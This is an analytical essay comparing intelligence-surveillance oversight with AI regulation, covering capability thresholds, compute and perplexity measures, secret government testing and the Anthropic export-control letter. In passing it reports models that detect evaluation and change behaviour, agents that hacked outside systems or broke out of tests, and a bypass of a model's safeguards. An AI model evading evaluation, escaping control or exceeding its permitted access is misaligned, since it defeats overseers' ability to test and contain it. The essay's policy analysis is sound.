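Part of her explanation is that legal compliance at the NSA takes so much of people's time that little is left for anything else. In a shorter Just Security piece, *The Problem With Legalism in the Surveillance State*, she counts more than a dozen offices that work on compliance or civil liberties. Only two had a role in policy, and they were the newest and smallest.

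Legal approval can also end debate about a programme too early. If the programme does not violate a right, the loss of privacy may get little or no weight, and officials can cite the court's approval as evidence that the programme is a good idea. Schlanger says the privacy board's 2014 report on Section 702 had little influence once the board declined to call the programme illegal.

The bulk collection of phone records illustrates her point. An NSA analyst could follow every rule in the court's orders, and so add nothing to the count of incidents, while the agency kept records of calls by nearly everyone in the country. Congress could not learn from an audit whether the collection was worth doing.

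Legalism has some merit, though, because an overseer can enforce a rule about who may search for what. An overseer who has to weigh privacy against security in secret, relying on the agency's own account of the benefits, will often find it hard to say no. Schlanger wants overseers to keep doing compliance work and to consider policy as well, though she admits this would not solve every problem.

### From a threat to a decision

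AI law gives more attention to possible harm. Under California's SB 53, a catastrophic risk must be "foreseeable and material" as well as large enough to pass the law's threshold of 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. The model must also do at least one of these things:

- give expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- without meaningful human oversight, carry out a cyberattack or do something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it;
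- evade the control of its developer or user.

The definition excludes harm from information that people could find elsewhere in much the same form. New York's amended RAISE Act follows California's definition. The version the legislature passed in 2025 had required at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage.

A regulator cannot test for "catastrophic risk" directly. It has to turn the phrase into something that a tester can do, usually in four steps:

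1. **Threat.** Describe who might do what. For instance, someone with a biology degree but little laboratory experience might use a model to make a dangerous virus.
2. **Test.** Choose tasks that represent the difficult parts. Testers might give one group of novices the model and another group only a search engine, then compare their work on a harmless virus.
3. **Threshold.** Decide in advance which result would be too dangerous, such as the first group completing twice as many steps.
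4. **Decision.** Release the model, add safeguards or keep it back.

Each step requires judgement. A model that passes a written biology exam may be of little use to someone whose cell cultures keep dying, and nobody knows exactly how many completed steps correspond to 50 deaths. SB 53 leaves developers to set their own thresholds. Kwon and Casper note that companies signing the EU's code of practice may define their own risk levels and decide which are acceptable. Under Executive Order 14409, by contrast, the NSA sets a classified threshold for cyber capabilities.

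The result of a capability test may also be too unclear to show whether a model has crossed a threshold. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it applied stricter safeguards against misuse for weapons because it could no longer rule out the danger, though it said it had not established that the model needed them. An FBI lawyer reviewing a search has an easier job, since whether the agent obtained approval is a yes-or-no question.

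Another difficulty is that recent models can detect when someone is evaluating them and change their behaviour, according to *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026).

### No successes in 300 attempts

Suppose that a tester asks a model to break into a well-protected computer 300 times, and it fails every time. This does not prove that the model cannot do it. If its true success rate is p and the attempts are independent, the chance of 300 failures is (1 − p)^300. The highest rate that the tester cannot rule out at 95 per cent confidence is the one that makes this chance 5 per cent:

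(1 − p)^300 = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.01.

A true success rate of about 1 per cent is therefore still possible. If users made 10,000 attempts at that rate, they could expect

10,000 × 0.01 = 100 successes.

The true rate could be much lower, or zero. To rule out a rate above 1 in 10,000, the tester would need about 30,000 failures in a row, which is expensive if each attempt takes hours of computing. The NSA could compare its errors with tens of millions of real searches, while a tester who examines a model before release has to run every attempt.

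The calculation also holds only if attackers use the same methods as the tester. If all 300 attempts used similar instructions, they provide little evidence about what an attacker with a better approach could do.

How much the remaining 1 per cent matters depends on the threat. A hacker who makes 10,000 attempts can usually tell at once which ones worked, so the 9,900 failures matter little. A person with 10,000 sets of instructions for making a virus may also have 100 that work, but would have to test them in a laboratory to find out which. A regulator could sensibly accept the same test result for one danger and reject it for the other.

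### Computing power as a substitute

Capabilities are hard to test, so laws use computing power to decide which models need attention. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The provider must notify the European Commission and can argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold. California and New York set the threshold at 10^26 operations, ten times as many.

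A major advantage of computing power as a measure is that a company can estimate it before training begins, when there is no model whose abilities it could test.

But the same amount of computing power produces a more capable model each year. Anson Ho, Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues estimated in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024) that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months. If that continued, a level of performance that now takes 10^26 operations would, in three years, take

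10^26 ÷ 2^(36/8) ≈ 4.4 × 10^24.

A company could then train an equally capable model below both thresholds. The total also leaves out the computing power a model uses when it answers, although many models do better on hard problems when they can work on them for longer. And a company can train a small model on a larger one's answers, which may give the small model much of the larger one's ability at a fraction of the cost.

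The thresholds still cover the largest developers, whose newest models presumably exceed them easily. They are likely to fall short later, when a smaller company can cheaply reproduce an ability that worried regulators in a large model. SB 53 requires a state department to reconsider the definition of a frontier model every year, but only the legislature can change it.

### The dispute over perplexity

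On 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that AI developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. Developers would have to show that they had adequate safeguards before passing each limit. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested using perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, as the yardstick.

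A language model assigns a probability to each possible next word. To calculate perplexity, a tester gives the model a real text and records the probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on that it assigned to the words that actually came next. For a text of N words,

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N).

If the model gave each correct word a probability of 1/4, its perplexity is 4, as if it had been choosing among four equally likely words. A lower number means better prediction. (In practice, models predict pieces of words.)

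Perplexity has an advantage over computing power because it measures the finished model. If a company finds a way to train a model with less computing power that predicts text equally well, the perplexity stays the same.

Anthropic replied on 4 December with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), in which its co-founder Jared Kaplan published the company's perplexity figures and offered to collaborate. But he argued that the measure misses much of what makes models capable, is easy to game, and would push developers towards more reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and the training rewards it for success. A model trained this way can become much better at writing software or finding security flaws without becoming better at predicting ordinary text. A company close to a perplexity limit could therefore keep improving its models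 through reinforcement learning.

Perplexity is also a poor way to compare a model's general abilities with a person's. In *Language models are better than humans at next-token prediction* (2022), Buck Shlegeris and colleagues asked people to predict the next piece of text. They did worse than even a small version of GPT-3, a model that nobody considered superhuman in any general sense.

Kaplan's objections seem decisive against using perplexity alone to limit what companies may build, but they are weaker against using it alongside computing power to decide which models to test first. Either way, a regulator would still need separate tests for biology and hacking, because perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, not whether it would help someone make a virus.

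OpenAI and Anthropic both have a commercial interest in where any limit is set. Intelligence agencies also have an interest in what their overseers count, as the dispute over the FBI's filter tool shows, but a court could settle that dispute by interpreting a statute. No statute specifies how to measure an AI model's general ability.

### Models that stay inside the company

A regulator may have good tests but no authority to run them, because many legal duties begin only when a company releases a model. SB 53 and the RAISE Act define "deploy" as making a model available to someone else, so a developer does not have to publish a report on a model that only its own staff use. The developer must review its risk assessments before using a model "extensively" internally, but Kwon and Casper point out that neither law defines "extensively".

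Internal models can be more dangerous than released ones. Companies sometimes use "helpful-only" versions trained to comply with any request. They may also let a model edit the company's code or launch training runs, which no customer could do. An internal model can also change every day. Kwon and Casper imagine one that a company assesses in January, then keeps training and connecting to new tools through February. By March it may be able to do quite different things, but the company need not have reported anything if it considered each change minor.

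A proposed federal law would let officials demand a developer's code, training data and model weights. But it would prohibit only the release of a model that broke the rules. Kwon and Casper think a company could use such a model internally for years without officials finding out.

The European Commission may soon have to defend its authority over internal testing. On 4 December 2026 Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as soon as that month, over hacks their agents had carried out during tests. According to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026), some lawyers argue that the AI Act does not cover such testing because it exempts research.

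The lawyers can point to Article 2(8) of the Act, which excludes "research, testing or development activity" before a company puts a model on the market or into service. The exclusion makes sense because a company should be able to discover that a model is dangerous without first meeting all the requirements for selling it.

Kwon and Casper, who wrote before the hacks, read the research exemptions narrowly. Putting an AI system into service includes supplying it for the developer's "own use", so they think the Act can cover a system that already does useful work inside the company. They also think that Article 2(6), a separate exemption for systems built solely for scientific research, would not protect a company that uses AI to develop its next commercial model. Signatories to the EU's code of practice are also expected to assess risks throughout a model's life, including during development.

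The weak point in Kwon and Casper's reading is that the Act's main provision on scope mentions general-purpose models only when a company places them on the market. To argue that the Act covers internal models, they rely on a recital, which explains the law but does not itself create legal duties.

Article 2(8) also exempts "testing in real world conditions" from the exclusion. This might help the Commission in cases where a company deliberately sent agents onto the open internet, as when OpenAI's researchers gave web tasks to the agents that later took over the German wiki. The exception less clearly covers an agent that broke out of a closed test, since the company never meant to test it in the real world. The exclusion is weakest for a model that was already on sale at the time.

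No court has decided any of this. If the companies win, the Commission could still examine a model after its release, but it might have no power over the tests in which the model first did something dangerous.

### Rights in AI law

Some AI law also concerns rights violations rather than capabilities. The EU's AI Act bans some uses because they violate people's rights, whatever the system's abilities. An employer may not use AI to infer workers' emotions, except for medical or safety reasons, and nobody may build a face-recognition database by indiscriminately collecting photographs from the internet. The Act's definition of systemic risk also includes harm to fundamental rights. Much like the FBI's overseers, Italy's data protection authority was checking whether an organization had broken a rule when it temporarily blocked ChatGPT in March 2023. It thought OpenAI had no legal basis for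 using personal data to train its models.

Margot Kaminski, a law professor at the University of Colorado, helps explain why these approaches are hard to combine. Her paper *Regulating the Risks of AI* (2023) describes how lawmakers in both the United States and Europe have turned to risk regulation, which tries to reduce harm before it happens. Kaminski warns that this method works best on harms that people can measure and struggles with others, such as a loss of dignity. It usually tries to fix a technology without asking whether people should use it at all, and it tends not to compensate people who have already been hurt.

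Her most important objection is that risk regulation can make a policy decision look like a technical one. For example, no experiment could show that SB 53's threshold of 50 deaths is the right number, and New York's legislature had first chosen 100. A company that decides which test score corresponds to such a disaster is also deciding how much danger other people should accept.

Schlanger thinks that lawyers' questions about surveillance crowd out the question of whether a programme is worthwhile, and Kaminski thinks that technical questions can do the same. An AI regulator that switched from counting incidents to measuring capabilities would still face this problem.

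### Capabilities in surveillance oversight

Intelligence overseers have also asked what a technology could do. In August 1975, Frank Church said of the NSA's interception systems, "that capability at any time could be turned around on the American people". He worried about what the NSA had already done and about what a future government might do with the systems.

In 2014, the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB) similarly concluded, unanimously, that Section 702 would be a "relatively poor vehicle to repress domestic dissent" because the agencies may not target Americans (quoted in PCLOB's *Report on the Surveillance Program Operated Pursuant to Section 702*, 2026). In 2020, the FBI searched the collected messages for people arrested at protests. The board may have been right about whom the agencies could target, but FBI staff could still misuse lawfully collected messages.

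Overseers sometimes also judge whether surveillance is useful. In another 2014 report, the board reported finding no case in which the bulk phone records had made a concrete difference to a counter-terrorism investigation of a threat to the United States. In 2026, the board's staff judged Section 702 to be useful, and reported that 63 per cent of the articles in the president's daily intelligence briefing in 2025 contained information from the programme, up from 59 per cent in 2024. This is evidence that analysts rely on the programme, but it does not show whether they could have got the information another way.

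Oversight can reduce a programme's usefulness too. FBI and Justice Department staff told the inspector general they worried that searches had fallen too far and that agents might miss a threat. Some agents apparently found the paperwork tiresome or feared punishment for an honest mistake. A compliance rate cannot measure this loss because it leaves out searches that agents should have made but did not.

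Britain has examined usefulness more systematically. In 2016 the lawyer David Anderson reviewed the agencies' powers to collect data in bulk. He and a small team with access to secret material examined about 60 case studies and asked whether the agencies could have achieved the same results by other means. Anderson found a proven case for three of the four powers. He called the case for the fourth, which would let agencies hack many devices at once, "not yet proven" because the agencies had not used it.

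## Government secrecy around AI testing

Britain published Anderson's review, even though most of the work he examined was secret. By contrast, hundreds of millions of people use frontier AI models, but the US government has not published its 2026 rules for testing new ones, and its testing centre has stopped publishing results. The overseer of a commercial company can therefore be as secretive as an intelligence agency.

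### Section 3 of Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), on 2 June. Much of it concerns defending computer networks. Section 3, on new models, gave officials 60 days to set up a secret test and a voluntary procedure for companies.

Officials use a "classified benchmarking process" to measure a model's cyber capabilities and decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA makes that decision but must consult the National Cyber Director (a White House official) and several others. Officials may share the assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate".

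Under the voluntary procedure, a developer can ask the government whether a model it is working on is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "trusted partners", and can help choose those partners. They get the model early so that organizations such as banks and hospitals can find and fix weaknesses in their systems before attackers have the same tool. Under section 3(c), nothing in the section authorizes a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models.

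There is a good case for giving the NSA this job. It probably employs many of the government's best hackers, and a hacking test loses much of its value once developers can train a model on the questions. But the NSA also breaks into foreign computers, so it has reason to want the models it is judging. A model that is very good at finding weaknesses is useful to the agency as well as dangerous. Three days after signing the order, Trump directed the national security agencies to work with industry to make the most advanced models broadly available to their own staff, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

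The Congressional Research Service also warns that a voluntary review leaves gaps if a major developer declines to take part. Another gap is that the benchmark covers only cyber capabilities, so the ability to help someone make a dangerous virus would not put a model over the NSA's threshold.

### A framework for invited companies

Officials finished the voluntary framework by the 1 August deadline and decided not to publish it. The order required secrecy for the benchmarking but not for the framework. The nonprofit Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026), filed in a lawsuit over the framework, quotes a White House official who told Axios that things being unclassified did not mean "we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

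The White House went over the text of its AI framework on 4 August with selected companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, according to *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026). Accounts differ on what the companies had seen before. Axios' *Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (2026) reported that companies had sent back edits to a draft. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reported on the day of the meeting that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had yet to see any details. Perhaps only some companies got the draft. Nobody at the meeting was allowed to scan or photograph the final text, so even companies that are supposed to follow it are more or less relying on memory.

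The public knows about the framework's contents from people at these briefings. They told Axios for *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) that it covers closed-source models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define "state-of-the-art". It excludes open models, which anyone can download and the developer cannot recall. Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026) collects other reported details. During the 30-day review, the model sits in a high-security environment that logs everyone's access, and even the developer's employees face restrictions on using it. Officials from several parts of the administration carry out the review. Axios found that the framework has no process for companies to publicly report incidents that a model causes before its release, such as the Hugging Face break-in.

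Critics who disagree about how much regulation AI needs object to this secrecy. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Americans for Responsible Innovation, a nonprofit that wants enforceable federal rules: "If only tech companies know what's in the rulebook, it doesn't work." It also quotes Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, who compares the administration's approach unfavourably with President Biden's and calls it a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime". In September more than two dozen organizations from the left and right asked the White House to publish the framework, according to *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* (Gold, 2026).

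One complaint about the secrecy is that it affects competition. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, points out that only the big companies have read the rules. Semafor's *White House's AI framework close hold fuels industry concerns* reports industry fears that other firms may not volunteer for a review they know little about. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, asks whether the framework stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does, Britain's AI Security Institute could lose early access to American models without being able to read the rule that blocks it.

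The White House did not answer Semafor's question about why it was keeping the framework private. Two concerns are decent reasons to leave out a few paragraphs, but they do not justify hiding a whole procedure whose outline is already in a public executive order. Companies may speak more frankly in confidence, and details of the secure testing environment might help a spy.

### The lawsuit over the framework

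The Freedom of Information Act lets anyone ask a federal agency for its records. The agency must release them unless one of nine exemptions applies, and a requester who disagrees with a refusal can sue. Amnesty's surveillance case failed for lack of standing, but that is rarely a problem here because being refused records is itself an injury.

Protect Democracy asked four federal bodies for the framework on 7 August. It also asked about GOLD EAGLE, a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities that the government had set up under the same executive order. By 1 September it had received nothing, and it sued. The two sides reached an agreement that month, and Protect Democracy narrowed its request. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) reports that on 30 October the Office of the National Cyber Director replied for all four bodies that it was withholding every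 page. The office did produce an index of what it was withholding.

| Withheld records | Pages | Claimed exemptions |
|---|---|---|
| The framework, dated 31 July 2026 | 7 | National security; a 2015 law on sharing cyber-threat information; internal government communications |
| A draft of the executive order, dated 24 May 2026 | 7 | Internal government communications |
| 28 emails and letters telling AI labs which trusted partners could have early access | 46 | National security; the 2015 law; confidential business information |

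The earliest message about trusted partners in the index dates from 25 June, so officials were clearing companies for early access five weeks before the framework was finished. Protect Democracy also requested records identifying the legal authority for the framework and GOLD EAGLE. The only such record the government listed is the draft of the executive order, which includes discussion with the Justice Department's legal advisers.

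The claimed exemptions look stronger for the lists of trusted partners than for the framework itself. The lists come from the developers' confidential customer lists, and a bank known to have early access to a powerful hacking tool might attract thieves. For the framework, the national security exemption covers only properly classified information, and in August an official had implied that the framework was not classified. The rules do let officials classify a document after someone has requested it, if a senior official takes part in the decision. A judge may want to know whether that happened, and why officials had already shown the text to company staff.

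The exemption for internal communications also fits poorly. In *Department of the Interior v. Klamath Water Users* (2001), the Supreme Court held that the exemption did not protect papers that Indian tribes had sent the department to support their own water claims. AI developers who help edit the rules for reviewing their own products also have an interest at stake. But the government also claims a privilege for the president's communications, which can protect finished documents. As of 6 November, Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on any of these questions.

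Outsiders can sue intelligence agencies for records under the same law they use to seek records of AI testing, so the right to sue does not in itself distinguish AI oversight from surveillance oversight. In *Project for Privacy and Surveillance Accountability v. ODNI*, a 2025 case summarized by the Justice Department, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence withheld parts of a letter from two senators, including Ron Wyden, citing the national security exemption and a law that protects intelligence sources and methods. The NSA has even broader protection, because a 1959 law lets it withhold even unclassified information about its activities. If the government moves more of its AI testing to the NSA, requests like Protect Democracy's will become much easier to refuse.

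### The civilian testing centre

CAISSI, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, used to give outsiders some idea of what government tests were finding. In November 2024, when it still had its original name, it published the results of joint tests of a new Claude model with its British counterpart. In 2026 officials told the centre to pause its public reports on models while they implemented the executive order, according to a *Wall Street Journal* story cited in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*.

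CAISSI's independence is also in doubt. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report on 12 October that three of its senior officials would move to the White House. They would report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, whose office later refused to release the framework. The same month, Trump put Jay Clayton, who oversees the country's intelligence agencies as director of national intelligence, in charge of coordinating federal efforts to keep the American lead in AI.

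*Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News on 8 November, cited two former officials who said that CAISSI's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The centre had no permanent leader. One director had lost the job within days of being hired in April, and his replacement resigned after a few months. Critics worry that the White House could change or bury findings that the technology industry dislikes. Others think that being closer to the president could give the centre more influence and money. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's.

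Informal reporting gives the White House influence without a clear record of who decided what, though its defenders may be right that a neglected office in the Commerce Department cannot do much. If the White House stops a CAISI evaluation, it does not have to explain itself to Congress, as a CIA director must after stopping an inspector general's investigation. Outsiders are also unlikely to notice now that the centre has stopped publishing.

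### The Commerce Department's letter to Anthropic

Ten days after the executive order disclaimed any licensing requirement, the government required a licence under a different law. On 9 June Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5, a public version of its Mythos 5 model with safeguards against hacking. Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) cites a person close to the company as saying that the government had tested Fable 5 and approved its release.

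At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, saying it needed a licence to export two of its models to any country or to give any foreign national access to them, including its own employees. Lutnick wrote that military intelligence users in China, Russia or elsewhere might deploy the models, and threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties". Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply, according to Protect Democracy. It could not reliably tell which users were foreign, so it withdrew both models worldwide within hours.

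Lutnick relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) explains that an agency must normally publish a draft of a new rule and invite comments, but the Commerce Department can impose a licence requirement on a company at once by sending it an "is informed" letter. The department had often used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China, but had never used export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

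Rozenshtein considers the legal argument plausible but far from certain. Export law can cover a model's weights, since sending them abroad is much like sending a blueprint. But Anthropic's customers never receive the weights. They send questions to Anthropic's computers and get answers back, and export controls have not traditionally covered remote access. In January the House of Representatives had passed a bill to extend the controls to remote access, which would probably have been unnecessary if the law already covered it.

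The two sides also disagreed about the facts. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. The partner was reportedly Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) reports that Amazon took its concerns to the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. Anthropic said the method exposed only a few minor weaknesses, which other public models could find. More than 80 cybersecurity specialists signed a letter supporting Anthropic. Outsiders could not tell who was right because the government did not publish its test.

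In July Jeffrey Kessler, who runs export controls at the Commerce Department, told a House committee that the letter had not gone through a review by other departments and did not need one (S&P Global, 2026). The State, Defense and Energy departments review export licence applications, but an "is informed" letter does not need their formal approval. Kessler insisted that the government had assessed the danger itself and had not simply acted on a phone call from Amazon's chief executive. Asked how the government could make the next company cooperate, he replied that companies now knew it had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models".

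That reply makes it hard to take the word "voluntary" in the executive order at face value. A developer can still decline a review, but it knows that the government could shut its model down by letter on a Friday evening. The government had also called Anthropic a supply-chain risk earlier that year, in the dispute over military uses of Claude. The government may have had a sound technical reason for the June letter, but retaliation is hard to rule out because the test was secret and the order applied to only one company.

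The department first restored access to Mythos 5 for certain trusted partners, whom it did not name. On 30 June, after 18 days, it lifted all controls on both models, according to Protect Democracy. S&P Global describes the restriction as only "partially reversed", but Anthropic had also announced that the controls had been lifted.

### Surveillance orders and silence

Anthropic told the public about the letter the day it arrived, and Reuters had seen a copy by Monday. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) notes that the government does not publish "is informed" letters. However, a company that receives one can generally talk about it. The chipmaker Nvidia told investors about one in 2022, five days after the government notified the company. Within five weeks of the Anthropic letter, journalists, lawyers and members of Congress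 from both parties were arguing over the letter or how the department used its powers.

A company that receives a surveillance order usually has to keep it secret. A court order that Edward Snowden leaked barred a Verizon subsidiary from telling its customers that it was handing over their phone records. In 2007 and 2008, Yahoo fought an order to help with warrantless surveillance. It lost, and the public did not learn until 2013 that Yahoo was the company in the case.

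The FBI can impose a gag on a company without going to a judge first. It can send an internet or telephone company a national security letter, which demands certain customer records, and forbid the company to mention it if an official certifies that disclosure could cause harm. In 2004 Nicholas Merrill, who ran a small internet business in New York, received one and sued. He could not identify himself as the plaintiff until 2010 or reveal everything the FBI had asked for until 2015. Congress has since made these gags easier to challenge, and companies can publish roughly how many letters they receive.

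The closest surveillance counterpart to the Anthropic case comes from Britain. In February 2025 the *Washington Post* reported that the British government had secretly ordered Apple to provide access to users' encrypted backups. British law forbids companies from revealing such orders without permission. Apple soon stopped offering its strongest encryption to new users in Britain, but could not say whether an order was the reason. Anthropic's customers also lost a product, but they learned the reason the same day.

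Gag orders on surveillance keep targets from finding out about it, a concern that would rarely apply to an AI model. Anthropic's announcement of the letter could not have caused Fable 5 to change its behaviour, although a precise description of the weakness might have helped hackers.

Developers may be less open in future cases than Anthropic was. Fable 5 was already on sale, so its disappearance needed an explanation. If the government objected to a model during the 30-day review, no customers would lose access, and the developer might quietly delay the release to stay on good terms with the officials who will review its next model. In late June OpenAI agreed, at the government's request, to limit its new models to vetted partners. Protect Democracy notes that there was no public order. The restriction still reached the news, but a court would have trouble reviewing a request that the company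 had accepted.

### Classified results inside a company

The NSA's benchmark could also bring surveillance-style secrecy to AI developers. If the agency shares a classified assessment of a model, only staff with security clearances may read it, and they must follow the same secrecy rules as intelligence staff. Suppose an assessment finds that a model can break into power stations, and the developer releases the model anyway. An engineer who objects can complain to a cleared official or a congressional intelligence committee. An engineer who shows the assessment to a reporter is likely to be prosecuted rather than just fired.

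Plaintiffs would also have trouble getting the document, because the government could invoke the state secrets privilege. The developer could not simply include it in a report to California's emergency office either. Classified testing could therefore weaken several outside checks on AI companies at once, even if officials introduced it for good reasons.

Even if the NSA keeps its test results secret, rivals and universities can usually test a released model themselves, whereas nobody outside the government can try out the NSA's surveillance systems. Outsiders cannot test a model that stays inside the company, so they would depend most on the government's assessment of unreleased models, which would also be the hardest for them to check.

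A government can keep its test questions classified and still publish the rules for testing. The European Union's AI Act requires officials to protect companies' trade secrets and source code, but their powers to evaluate models and the fines they can impose are public. The US government could keep the NSA's questions classified while publishing the testing framework, the dates of each review and the reasons for blocking a model. Developers would then know what the government expects, and outsiders could tell whether it treats Anthropic differently from OpenAI.

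## Which surveillance lessons carry over

Secret testing gives AI oversight some of the problems of surveillance oversight, but the same remedies will not necessarily work. A surveillance lesson is a general claim about what makes oversight fail or work, which people draw from the record of intelligence agencies. Such lessons usually come as advice, for example that an overseer should employ its own engineers. Four steps can test whether the advice suits AI developers:

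1. Find the cause of the original failure.
2. List the conditions that the cause needed.
3. Check whether those conditions hold for AI developers.
4. Decide whether to keep the lesson, limit it to some cases or drop it.

People tend to apply lessons from surveillance to AI without checking whether the reasons behind them still hold. Surveillance victims rarely got a remedy, mostly because nobody told them they were victims. That reason doesn't apply to everyone whom AI might harm, so the surveillance experience alone doesn't justify demanding a remedy for all AI victims.

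### Relying on what the overseen body reports

In May 2006 the surveillance court first let the NSA collect phone records in bulk. An analyst could search them for a number only if specific facts gave reason to suspect that the number was linked to terrorism. The NSA also kept an "alert list" of numbers that interested its analysts, and checked incoming records against it every day. In August 2006 the NSA told the court that every foreign number on the list had passed the suspicion test. It gave a similar description in every later report, up to December 2008.

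The NSA's description was inaccurate, as the Department of Justice admitted in its *Memorandum of the United States in Response to the Court's Order* (2009). According to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court's *Order* (2009), only 1,935 of the 17,835 numbers on the list in January 2009 had passed, or about 11 per cent.

Nobody seems to have planned this. The NSA lawyer who drafted the first report had asked colleagues to make sure everything in it was "absolutely true", but none of them corrected it. They had apparently understood the same terms in different ways. The NSA said no single person had a complete technical understanding of the system. In a separate lapse, 31 analysts searched the records over five days in April 2008 without knowing it.

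Judge Reggie Walton was sceptical of the claim that some NSA staff had believed the suspicion test covered only "archived" records. That reading would have let the agency avoid the test by choosing where to store its data. He concluded that the safeguards had "never functioned effectively". He wrote that the court "must rely heavily on the government" to monitor such a large programme, but that it no longer had confidence in the government's efforts. For about six months, the NSA generally needed the court's approval for each number it wanted to search.

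It happened again two years later, when the government sent the court a letter of "clarification" about Section 702 on 2 May 2011. The letter disclosed that when the NSA tapped internet cables, it sometimes collected whole bundles of messages, such as a snapshot of an inbox, because one message in the bundle concerned a target. It had done this since before the court first approved the programme in 2008. In the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court's *Memorandum Opinion* of October 2011, Judge John Bates counted this as the third "substantial misrepresentation" about a major programme in less than three years. He held that the NSA's handling of the bundles broke the statute and the Constitution, and gave the government 30 days to fix it or stop.

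In *The NSA Documents, Part II*, Wittes and Bateman (2013) find it redeeming that the government itself told Bates about the problem. The court then questioned officials for months and made them change the programme. But Bates still needed the NSA to tell him how many Americans' messages it had collected. The agency examined a sample, which suggested tens of thousands a year, but refused his request for a further count, according to the blog emptywheel.

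The NSA's own inspections didn't help much either. Emptywheel reports that the agency's lawyers spot-checked a similar programme for internet records twice a quarter from 2004 to 2009. Nearly all of its records still included some data that the court had not authorized.

The public could not have corrected any of these accounts. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse notes that the government released Bates's opinion after a records request from the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group. The release came in August 2013, when Snowden's documents were already in the newspapers.

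The court failed because it had to rely on the NSA's account of how the programmes worked. The errors lasted for years only because no one outside the NSA could inspect its systems and the agency's own staff misunderstood or misdescribed them.

Both conditions can hold at an AI developer. Under California's SB 53, in the text published by Counsel Stack, an incident report must give the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use of a model. New York's RAISE Act requires the same four things and does not let private plaintiffs sue under it, according to IRMI, an insurance and risk publisher. A developer could probably fit the report on one page. CalMatters (2025) reports that California legislators and the governor can see these reports, possibly with redactions. The public will get an annual summary from January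 2027, but the California Legislature requires it to be anonymous and aggregated, so readers could not check an entry against a particular company's actions.

An earlier version of SB 53 would have required developers to hire outside auditors every year, after a delay to let an auditing industry grow, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis. The final law dropped that requirement. It prohibits materially false statements about catastrophic risk, but the Assembly describes an exemption for statements that the developer made in good faith and that were reasonable in the circumstances. The NSA lawyer's August 2006 report might have met at least the good-faith requirement.

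Suppose a developer falsely tells California that an unreleased model cannot break out of its test environment. Customers, rivals and universities cannot run the model. A plaintiff could demand the test results in discovery, but only after someone had been injured. Investors could sue only after the news came out and lowered the share price. A reporter would need a source and could not easily check the claim. California's emergency office has no power to inspect the model, and the European Commission's authority over internal testing is in dispute. The victim of an escape might raise the alarm, as Hugging Face did, but by then it would be too late for the developer's report to help prevent the escape.

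LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains that employees can now report a developer that makes materially false statements or fails to report an incident. This is an advantage over the NSA, but it works best against lies. A whistleblower must know that a report is wrong, and the people who reviewed the NSA's report in 2006 apparently did not. AI developers misunderstand their own systems too. OpenAI did not at first recognize its own agents in the Hugging Face break-in, and Anthropic's search of its test runs missed an earlier intrusion.

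The lesson therefore applies almost fully to unreleased models, but less to released ones, because anyone with an account can test some of what the developer says about them. To check claims about an unreleased model, an overseer would need to read the logs, question the engineers and run the model.

### Notifying and compensating the people affected

When victims never learned of the surveillance, the obvious reform is to notify them once secrecy no longer matters and to compensate those the agency wronged. German law generally requires the intelligence services to notify people after intercepting their communications, unless this would defeat the purpose of the interception. This reform works only if the agency knows whom it affected and those people can use the information.

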